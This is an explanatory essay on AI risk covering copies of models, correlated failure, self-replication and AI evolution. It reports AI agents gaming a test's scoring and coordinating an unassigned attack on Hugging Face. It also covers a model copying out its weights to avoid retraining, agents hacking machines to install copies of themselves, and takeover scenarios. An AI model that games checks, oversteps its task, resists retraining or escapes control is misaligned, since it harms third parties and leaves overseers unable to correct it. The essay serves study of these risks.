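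Automated systems can also act on warnings that give people too little time to respond. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) found indicators in simulated markets that could reliably signal a likely flash crash about one minute ahead. A committee could do little in a minute, but an exchange's computer could pause trading in much less time. Since the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic has been developing systems to detect autonomous attacks early, and it used Claude to analyse the evidence from that case.

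However, a brake works only if it covers the type of failure that occurs and people have set the right conditions for triggering it. In May 2010, US markets already had circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading after a large fall, but they were not triggered. Duffy testified that the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell by just under 10%, while the rules required a 20% fall at that time of day. Knight had a control that blocked orders at prices too far from the market's, but it did not cover the 212 orders that caused the trouble.

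Designers often learn what to guard against from the last accident, but they may learn too little from it. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to set real prices. It then changed that system and added a check of test data to a list of precautions. The SEC criticised the firm for preventing only a repeat of the same problem and never asking whether its other systems could send out wrong orders.

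AI could make the next failure harder to foresee. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and then act to make such stress more likely. A designer who had planned only for faulty code could miss this risk, because the program would be working as intended.

Safeguards that stop or slow a system can also do harm when they work as designed. During the Flash Crash, many trading firms' systems shut themselves down after the sudden fall in prices, so that staff could check whether the data were right. This was sensible for each firm, but these firms normally supplied many of the offers to buy, and their withdrawal left some shares with almost no buyers. Some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of them. Duffy adds that when the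 New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in certain shares, orders moved to electronic exchanges with even fewer buyers.

In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market early twice in its first four days. Many observers thought that traders had helped trigger the halts by hurrying to sell before they could be trapped. The regulator suspended the rule that week.

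Exchanges have since refined their automatic trading pauses, but the difficulty remains. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes a two-minute pause in US share-index futures if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour overnight. These rules apply regardless of why prices are moving. On 9 April 2025, the day the US government announced a pause in new tariffs, automatic pauses stopped trading in index futures several times, according to the data company Databento. Traders had real news to respond to that day, but the exchange's system still briefly delayed them.

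A tighter limit catches more failures but also produces more false alarms. The right limit depends on how much harm an unnecessary stop does. A five-second pause in trading does very little harm, so an exchange can stop often. If the water company stopped its pumps at every strange sensor reading, it would protect its pipes but leave the town without water, and an attacker could cause the same outage by faking a reading.

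## Many copies of one system

A developer that can afford to train a large model can afford to run a great many copies of it, because training takes far more computing power than running a copy. To produce one token, the computer passes the input through the network once. To learn from one token during training, it makes the same pass and then works backwards to calculate how to adjust each weight, which takes about three times as much computation in total. The computing power used to train a model on ten trillion tokens could therefore produce about 30 trillion tokens with it. The model's size hardly affects this ratio, since a bigger model needs proportionally more computation for both training and running.

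OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on roughly 300 billion tokens, so the same computing power could have produced about 900 billion. Jacob Steinhardt estimates that people think at 380 words a minute. At that speed, one person would need about 3,400 years without a break to get through 900 billion tokens. The 900 billion figure is somewhat high, because chips usually do fewer useful calculations per second when they generate text than when they train a model. It also measures only quantity. GPT-3 could not do most jobs, and running more copies would not have changed that.

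### Karnofsky's 300 million years

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied the same reasoning to a future human-level system in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined a system that could do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer, and assumed that it would arrive around 2036. He adapted his two main figures from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra. Training the system would take 10^30 calculations, and running one copy at human speed would take 10^14 calculations a second. Then

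10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years of work

Karnofsky concludes that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Each copy could also work around the clock, so in one year it would work more hours than a person does in four years at about 2,000 hours a year.

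The sum gives a total amount of work, but the number of copies that can run at once depends on how many chips the developer has. If it uses only the chips it trained the model on, the copies will take as long as training did to perform 10^30 calculations. So 300 million copies could run at once if training took a year, and more if training was quicker.

The result also depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With her figure and the same amount of training computation, the total falls to about 30 million years. He points out that her central assumptions taken together would give a larger total than his, because they also require much more computation for training.

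Karnofsky treats the first few hundred million copies as a starting point, since they could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip. He argues that a population of this size with human-like skills could defeat humanity if it tried to, even if no single copy were cleverer than a capable person. Bostrom's argument, by contrast, relies on abilities far beyond the human level. Karnofsky's argument still depends on ability as well as numbers, since every copy in his scenario can do research and make plans.

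### What the argument assumes

Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that people keep building AI systems that coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity. He leaves why the systems would do this to later posts. He therefore draws a conclusion about what such a population could do, without estimating how likely one is to exist.

Copies of a model have the same weights and tendencies, but they may not share a goal, because their instructions can put them on opposite sides. For example, two rival firms might each use a copy to win customers from the other. Assuming a shared goal is an even stronger assumption for models from different companies. A common objection is that no single group of AI systems could dominate, because many firms and governments will have AI. Karnofsky replies that only the totals matter if AI systems in general have different goals from people and are willing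 to work together. His reply answers the objection only if the systems on both sides would rather cooperate with each other than with their owners.

People could also switch the servers off. Karnofsky suggests that the copies might recruit human allies to rent property and computers for them, or hide their activity on a company's own machines. Once they had a safe base, they could acquire money and weapons and make more copies. He thinks a large population would probably find some way to do this, but his examples are speculative. This step depends more on how well the copies can deceive and persuade people than on how many copies there are.

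A critic who examined the 2036 scenario later in 2022 questioned whether anyone could afford such a system or find uses for so many copies. At 2021 prices, 10^30 calculations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. The critic therefore expected governments to fund and direct much of the development. The United States and China would be competing for the technology, and whichever developed it first might have sole use of it for only six months to two years. During that time, that country might use the copies for weapons, surveillance and mining instead of the commercial research that Karnofsky describes.

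The critic also doubted that an organisation could absorb hundreds of millions of new workers in a year. Somebody has to divide up the work and order the tasks, and many inventions need factories, customer trials and regulatory approval before they have any value. AI managers could do some of the organising, and research may be easier to divide than other work. The critic held these views only weakly, and still found Karnofsky's conclusion about a takeover plausible, because that conclusion did not seem to depend on having so many workers.

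### Steinhardt's smaller forecast

In 2023 Steinhardt made a similar calculation for a leading model in 2030. He estimated that the computing power used to train it would be enough to run it for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. His figure is less than a hundredth of Karnofsky's total. It is also lower than Cotra's estimates, and he guessed that this was mainly because he expected developers to run short of human-written text. With less training data, there is a smaller gap between the computing power needed to train a model and the amount needed to run it.

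At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies could each do a year's human work in 2.4 months, but only if the developer had enough chips to run them all at that speed at once. On the chips used for training, the work would again take as long as the training had. Steinhardt assumed only that the training would take less than 1.2 years.

He also described how an operator could replace 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as fast, by spreading its calculations over more chips. The single copy does a fifth as much work in the same time, but it finishes a job that can't be split among copies much sooner.

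Operators already run large numbers of agents, though far fewer than in these forecasts. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of hacking tests, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It is hard to estimate from one set of tests how many agents a company could run if it used all its chips. Steinhardt's rough figures for ChatGPT in January 2023 imply that it was already producing about as many words each day as 50,000 people thinking non-stop.

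### What extra copies add

Copies can work side by side, which is their simplest advantage. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which one agent plans an investigation and creates others to search for different information at the same time. The system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. It also used 3.75 times as many tokens, so some of the gain came from doing more work. The extra token use matters little to an attacker with plenty of chips, since running more copies is a convenient way to use them.

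Copies also make a system harder to stop. If the water company's security team shuts down one copy that is probing its network, the attacker can start another from the same weights. The new copy will have the same skills, though it will need a record of what the first one did to continue its work. A group of human hackers cannot replace an arrested expert as easily.

The third advantage is shared learning. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued that copies can share what they learn far more directly than people can. Suppose a thousand copies each work through different examples, and the training algorithm calculates how each copy's weights should change. A central computer averages the thousand changes and applies the result to every copy, so each benefits from examples that only the others have seen. People can't combine what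 they know this way, because a connection in one brain has no exact counterpart in another. They have to put their knowledge into words, and the listener then has to learn it.

Steinhardt, who credits Hinton with the argument, estimated that a million copies learning at human speed could gain about 2,500 years of experience in a day. He did not expect much loss from combining so many updates, because developers already train on batches of millions of tokens. The estimate assumes that the developer keeps updating the weights while people use the model. In most current products, the weights stay fixed between releases, and agents that learn something during a task have to pass it on as text.

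### Why a thousand copies do not do a thousand times as much

Computing power is the first limit on the number of copies. A fixed number of chips can run only so many copies at a given speed, and starting more copies slows the rest down.

Many tasks also cannot be fully divided among agents. Amdahl's law applies to extra workers as it does to faster ones, so if only half of a job can be shared out, even a thousand agents cannot finish it more than twice as fast as one. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested this prediction on teams built from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The teams wrote a mathematics library, built a data-analysis program and drew images in code. The tasks came in versions whose steps depended on one another to different degrees. Tasks with more independent parts generally gained more from larger teams, as the law predicts, although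 the results varied by model.

Sometimes the part of a task that can't be divided among copies is a person's work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company. The problem would be much greater at the scale Steinhardt forecast. He guessed that a copy in 2030 would need outside guidance every several hours. If each copy needed five minutes of a person's time every five hours, one supervisor could look after 60 copies, and the 1.8 million copies in his forecast would need 30,000 supervisors on duty day and night. An operator who did not care about mistakes could skip the supervision, though the copies might then waste much of their work.

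Agents also spend effort coordinating with one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for one agent. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, one agent succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for the teams.

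The records of the planning task show what went wrong. A single agent built a wall by looking up the recipe, laying out the materials and assembling them. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the building to a third, although the first two jobs hardly needed doing, and then used much of its budget on messages. Financial research suited a team better because one agent could read company filings while another searched the news.

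The study also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide, because the study's statistical model accounts for only about 37% of the variation in performance. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of computing among several agents, but an attacker who can pay for more computing may gain from a team even if the team uses it inefficiently.

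### Correlated failure

Organisations often guard against mistakes by asking a second person to check the first one's work. If two people each miss a fault 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in one case in 10,000. With two copies of one model, the figure could be as high as one in 100, because whatever misled the first copy may mislead the second. A correlated failure occurs when many copies make the same mistake at once because they share weights.

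A formula from survey statistics shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra copies. If N copies give answers with an average correlation of ρ, they provide as much information as

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent copies. At a correlation of zero, 30 copies are worth 30. At 0.5 they are worth about two, and adding more never raises the value above two. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used this formula to study teams of up to 30 copies. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, copies of one small model already had a correlation of about 0.97 before they had communicated, so 30 of them were worth about one.

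On mathematics problems where the copies could answer with any number, 30 copies that revised their work separately produced about as much variety as six independent ones. When they saw one another's answers, they produced only about as much as two. Of the changes that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing models from different developers raised the limit on variety. They worked mainly with small models answering fixed questions, so larger models on open-ended tasks may vary more. More variety is also not always better, since copies that all give the right answer show no variety.

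Using a mix of models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes may therefore be shared.

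Tests in other fields have had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the majority vote did not always select that answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

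Correlated failure can make accidents much worse without making mistakes more common. Suppose that 200 water companies use copies of one model to control their pumps, and that each copy makes a serious mistake on one day in a thousand. If the mistakes are independent, one company fails about every five days, and repair crews can deal with it. If the same unusual conditions mislead every copy, all 200 companies fail together about once in three years. The average number of failures per day is the same in both cases, but in the second case no neighbouring company has crews or water to spare.

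The same correlation can hold an attacker back. If one copy overlooks a flaw in the pump software, the next thousand may overlook it too, unless they receive different instructions or happen to try something different. The correlation also helps developers make repairs, because correcting the weights fixes the fault in every copy that receives the update. Copies on machines outside the developer's control would keep the fault.

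### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 hundreds of agents, nearly all of them copies of one model, attacked a real company that nobody had told them to attack. METR's account comes from two of its employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and records of the agents' work. They describe the agents as believing and wanting things, based on the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

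On 8 July OpenAI started experiments with ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. For an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, the flaw does not allow a break-in, so OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents an impossible task. Some of them found a way to exchange messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest were mostly or entirely copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

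The agents were trying to get passing scores on tasks they could not complete honestly. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up any such check. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on the agents' message board probably went into projects to get round the check they expected. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the scoring worked. Shared weights may have helped spread the false conclusion, but the agents had also read the same paper and one another's messages, so the case does not show how much each contributed.

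#### How the agents divided the work

The agent that had set up the message board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task, and the newer agent became a leading coordinator. It complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed on parts of their work. METR's investigators traced 30 agents chosen at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

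Some agents recruited others that had little of their computing budget left, persuading them to run experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing but would give the rest useful information. During the attack, new coordinators assigned agents to specialise in different parts of the operation. The group also developed rules for reserving shared tools, and it began using personal mailboxes for messages. One agent created a mailbox that nobody used, but a few hours later another apparently had the same idea independently, and others copied it.

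Most of the attackers joined on 11 July, after one agent had made a breakthrough and a second had confirmed it. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them took part, some perhaps only briefly. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate in other settings might partly explain this, but the investigators did not examine that possibility.

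The attack supports part of Karnofsky's assumption about coordination. Hundreds of copies took up a common project that no person had assigned, and organised themselves within days. But besides having the same weights, many of them were in the same situation, because they faced impossible tasks. They also had the narrow goal of passing a test, and the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used the message board.

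#### How much the numbers helped

METR's investigators conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One agent could not have run some of the experiments, because they required a participant to sacrifice its own task while others recorded the result. During the period investigated, the group never found a general way to fool the scoring program. The agents sometimes got into conflicts, and the investigators found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

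A person reading one message a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly five months to read 70,000 messages, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. They warn that these copies often made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was. Because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, the investigators also could not rule out that the copies helping them had misled them on purpose.

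Companies that run large groups of agents will face the same problem while the agents are still working. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that existing institutions assume people can supervise at human speed, and that communication among agents could exceed all communication that involves people.

The attack lost most of its force early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. Nobody has established why, though the investigators think an outside process probably ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

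## Programs that copy themselves to new machines

A self-replicating program can spread without anyone deciding how many copies there should be. Shutting down the original doesn't stop the copies on other people's machines, and somebody has to find and remove each of those. When an operator starts the copies, it decides how many to run, pays for the chips and can switch them off. OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could also end their runs. An operator would also start the hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's argument.

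### Two worms that understood nothing

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first internet worms on 2 November 1988. A common but rough estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm had no instructions to damage anything, but Morris had programmed it to install itself one time in seven even on computers already running a copy. The copies piled up until many machines became too slow to use.

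The Slammer worm was simpler and much faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The program was 376 bytes long, about as much data as five lines of printed text. With delivery information added, it fitted into one 404-byte packet, the unit in which computers send data over the internet.

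A machine infected with the Slammer worm sent the whole program in one packet to random internet addresses, on average about 4,000 times a second in the early phase. Any vulnerable machine that received the packet started doing the same. Slammer didn't wait for replies, and its numbers doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. The Code Red worm of 2001 also tried random addresses, but it had to wait for each machine to answer before it could send itself, and its numbers doubled every 37 minutes.

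Guessing addresses at random was enough to reach that rate. Of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses, at least 75,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, or about one in 57,000. At 4,000 guesses a second, each copy would find a new machine about every 14 seconds. The new copies would start guessing too, so the total would double in about ten seconds, which is close to the measured figure.

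The Slammer worm spread despite two mistakes in its code for generating random addresses. The mistakes limited each copy to part of the internet, but different copies started from different numbers, so together they covered the addresses that each one missed.

### How fast copies multiply, and why they stop

As long as each copy keeps producing new ones at a steady rate, the number of copies is

N = N0 × 2^(t/T)

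where N0 is the number at the start, t is the time that has passed and T is the doubling time. With one copy at the start and a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, there would be about 130 copies after one minute, 18,000 after two and 2.4 million after three. The number would pass 75,000 after two minutes and 18 seconds.

Slammer's growth slowed as it ran out of machines to infect. Once half of the vulnerable machines are infected, half of the worm's guesses that find a vulnerable machine are wasted on one that already has a copy. At 90%, nine in ten are wasted. This kind of growth follows an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens, like the growth of an animal population that runs short of food. Slammer's copies also slowed each other down by congesting the network. After about three minutes they were sending more than 55 million packets a second, and parts of the internet could carry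 no more. Even so, the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

Like the Morris worm, Slammer did its damage just by spreading. Its traffic led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines and interference with elections. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) also reports that data-entry terminals failed at the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington.

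Many networks began blocking Slammer's packets within an hour, which was quick by human standards, but the worm had already reached almost every machine it could. The blocking therefore reduced the traffic without limiting the spread. Moore and colleagues conclude that defences against such worms have to be automatic. They also warn that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped sending packets after ten minutes and stayed hidden on 75,000 machines for later use.

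Slammer was easy to block because every copy sent the same packet to the same port, a numbered entry point that little other important traffic used. If the worm had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. Microsoft had also released a repair for the flaw about six months earlier. A machine with that repair was safe however many copies of Slammer there were, because the worm had only one way in and could not find another. The Morris worm had several ways in, but its author had chosen all of them in advance, and programmers published repairs within about a day.

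### RepliBench

An AI agent might be able to look for another way in, but it has much more to do than Slammer did. It must get a model's weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, install everything the new copy needs, and keep the copy running. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures these skills with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

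In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tests, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

AISI still considered models unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. The tests simplify the tasks, and a real attempt would require an agent to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The models were also weaker at the later stages of installing a copy on a new computer and keeping access to it than at getting money and computing power.

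### The Palisade experiments

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their organisation, Palisade Research, studies dangerous abilities in AI systems. In each run, the researchers told an agent to break into a particular computer and install a working AI model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

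The agents from Anthropic and OpenAI could not copy themselves because those companies keep their models' weights private, so these agents copied Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights anyone can download. The Qwen models copied their own weights.

| Agent | Release | Copied | Successes, leaving out refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
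| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in 15% of all runs. Opus 4.6 refused in four of its 40 runs and succeeded in 73% of all runs.

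Breaking in was easier than copying and installing. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in every run but produced only two working copies, so Anthropic's later models mostly improved at copying and installing. The targets were easy to break into because each had one simple flaw, none of the defences a company would normally have, and login details stored where real systems rarely keep them. The agents also did not have to find a target. Air and colleagues think finding machines both vulnerable and powerful enough is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory.

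The 81% figure is a poor guide to how fast a population of copies would grow. The copies that Opus 4.6 installed were Qwen models, which succeeded in 19% of their attempts to copy themselves. Later generations of Qwen3.5-122B, which faced different targets, succeeded 9% of the time in the second round and 6% in the third.

The researchers also ran one test on rented computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first machine. It broke into the second machine and copied itself there, and each new copy did the same to the next machine, with a different flaw to find each time. The whole chain took two hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had prepared each target and set up the route to it, but no one helped with the break-ins or the copying.

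Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If every attempt took an hour, a third of them succeeded and there were always more targets, the number of copies would double about every 2.4 hours, and one copy would become about 1,000 in a day. Slammer doubled roughly 1,000 times as fast. At the slower pace, defenders could reduce the number of copies by removing more than a quarter of them every hour, but few organisations work that quickly. Air and colleagues cite a security company's finding that the median time to detect an intrusion is ten days.

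#### Who would start it

Palisade's agents copied models because the researchers told them to. A criminal or a government could give the same instruction, so misuse doesn't require a model that tends to replicate on its own. Refusals offer little protection when a model's weights are public, since anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

Loss of control would require the system to start replicating against its operators' wishes. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Air and colleagues describe an experiment that provoked similar behavior, in which other researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When it had the chance, the model then copied its weights out in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. This shows that a model can behave this way under contrived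 conditions, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

OpenAI and Anthropic used to list self-replication among the abilities that could trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI has since moved it to a research category that does not delay releases, and Anthropic dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026.

### The cost of carrying a model

Much of the difference in speed between Slammer and an AI agent comes from size. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes, or 432 gigabits, and take about seven minutes to transfer at one gigabit a second. The file is more than 130 million times the size of Slammer's packet. A transfer that large is easier to notice, although companies that work with AI routinely move such files.

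The new copy also needs a machine that can run it. Slammer could run on any machine with the faulty database software. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a specialised processor that costs thousands of dollars to buy, or one to two dollars an hour to rent, and Qwen3.5-122B needed two more powerful ones. Few servers on the internet have such processors, so growth would level off early, as Slammer's did when it ran short of vulnerable machines. Air and colleagues expect this to become less of a limit as capable models get smaller and more companies buy suitable processors. They also suggest that a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B could run on the best graphics cards sold to consumers.

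### What understanding adds

Before AI agents, a worm could change its methods only if people changed it. The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, generated 250 internet addresses a day where its copies could look for updates. Defenders began registering those addresses in advance to cut the copies off. The copies had no way to understand what the defenders were doing, but the worm's creators did, and in March 2009 they got round it by releasing a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day.

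An AI agent could do some of this work itself on each machine. In Palisade's chain of four computers, repairing the first flaw would not have protected the others, because the copies found a different flaw each time. Some agents, most often Opus 4.6, also realised that the Qwen weights were public and, without anyone suggesting it, downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the original machine. A filter that checked only for large transfers between the two machines would have missed this download.

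A self-copying program that understands the systems it attacks can therefore break into more machines, but fewer machines can run it because the model that provides this understanding is so large. At present, the model's size probably limits the program's spread much more than its understanding helps, since the flaws in Palisade's tests were simple and suitable processors are scarce. Weaknesses shared by all the copies would also help defenders, but defenders could not count on a single patch to stop every copy, the way Microsoft's patch stopped Slammer.

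### Replicators that evolve

A program that copies itself might also become more capable without anyone improving it. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will go through natural selection. By the biologist Richard Lewontin's widely used definition, natural selection doesn't require DNA and happens wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and multiply at different rates because of those characteristics.

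Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, is mainly concerned with AI products that companies choose to copy. Suppose one firm tells its AI agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second firm's agents have more options, so they will tend to earn more, and other firms will copy them. Over many rounds, Hendrycks expects competition to favour agents that deceive people, seek power and resist being shut down, even if no developer wants those traits, because developers who build safer agents would lose business to rivals.

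He also points out that evolution depends on the number of generations, whatever their length. Suppose one replicator in a million has a change that lets it leave 10% more copies per generation than the rest. Its descendants will make up half the population after about 145 generations, which takes about 3,600 years if a generation lasts 25 years, as in people, but only six days if it lasts an hour.

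Programs have evolved in this way in the laboratory. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* describes Tierra, a system built by the ecologist Thomas Ray in which small programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory. The only pressure was to copy quickly, and the programs became steadily shorter. Some began using other programs' copying instructions instead of their own. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, programs with defences against these parasites appeared next, followed by parasites of the parasites. Ray did not design any of these changes, but he deliberately introduced copying errors, and the programs ran in an environment built for them.

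Most computer viruses don't evolve, because their copies are identical. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich ask in *The Selfish Machine?* where variation among AI systems would come from, since computers copy files almost perfectly. Palisade's replicas differed in how the agents had set them up, but a copy of a model's weights is normally identical to the original. Inherited differences would have to come from something else, such as agents retraining their copies or rewriting their instructions.

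Boudry and Friederich's main objection to Hendrycks's argument is that people choose which AI systems to reproduce. They compare this to animal breeding, in which fierce competition can still produce docile dogs and cattle. Engineers can also foresee some effects of a change and redesign a system from scratch, which blind selection cannot do. Boudry and Friederich still accept part of Hendrycks's conclusion. They think selection could make highly capable AI systems very dangerous if the systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

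The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different objection in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), asking why Hendrycks relied on verbal argument when biology and economics have many mathematical models of selection. Without such a model, it is hard to tell how strong the pressure towards selfish traits would have to be to outweigh developers' efforts to remove them.

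In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also distinguish breeding from an "ecosystem" in which nobody controls reproduction, but they are less confident that breeding is safe. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that farmers have mostly bred animals for traits that don't affect the farmers' control over them. Developers, by contrast, breed AI systems for cognitive ability, which may make the systems harder to control. Developers also have to judge complex systems largely by their behaviour, and tests can miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

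The two sides disagree most about how soon an ecosystem could arise. Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that it is further away than the three scientists suggest. The scientists cite the Palisade experiments in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) and call for regulation before the danger is certain. They concede that the replication seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution". The experiments show that models can copy themselves under favourable conditions, but evolution would also require inherited differences and enough machines for many generations of copies.

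Selection among self-copying models might not favour the more capable ones. In the Tierra simulation, shorter programs spread because they copied faster. On real networks, a smaller model would also copy faster, and it could run on more machines, so selection might favour small models with little understanding. Larger models would have the advantage only if defenders closed the easy ways into machines often enough that finding new ways in mattered more than copying quickly.

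## The difference between processing information and understanding it

A machine can store, copy and send a message without understanding it. The Slammer worm, for example, spread by making exact copies of its 376 bytes. Engineers also measure information without regard to its meaning, which the mathematician Claude Shannon called "irrelevant to the engineering problem" in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). They need to know only how many different messages a communication system might have to carry.

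If there are M possible messages, all equally likely, then each one carries log₂ M bits of information. A pump controller that can receive any of eight equally likely commands gets three bits with each, whether the command switches on a lamp or floods a street. When some messages are likelier than others, the average is

information per message = sum of p × log₂(1/p)

where p is the probability of each message. An alarm that sounds on one day in a thousand provides about 0.011 bits a day on average, and a daily coin toss provides one bit. The coin therefore gives nearly 90 times as much information, although only the alarm is any use to the staff. Warren Weaver, who wrote an introduction to Shannon's theory, warned readers not to confuse information with meaning, since pure nonsense can carry as much information as a message full of meaning.

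Shannon also tested how closely a procedure that ignores meaning could imitate English. To choose each letter according to the one before it, he opened a book at random and copied a letter. He then turned to another page, read until he found the same letter, and copied the letter that followed. Anyone could use this method with a book in a language they couldn't read, but when Shannon applied it to whole words, it produced stretches such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this".

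### The Chinese Room

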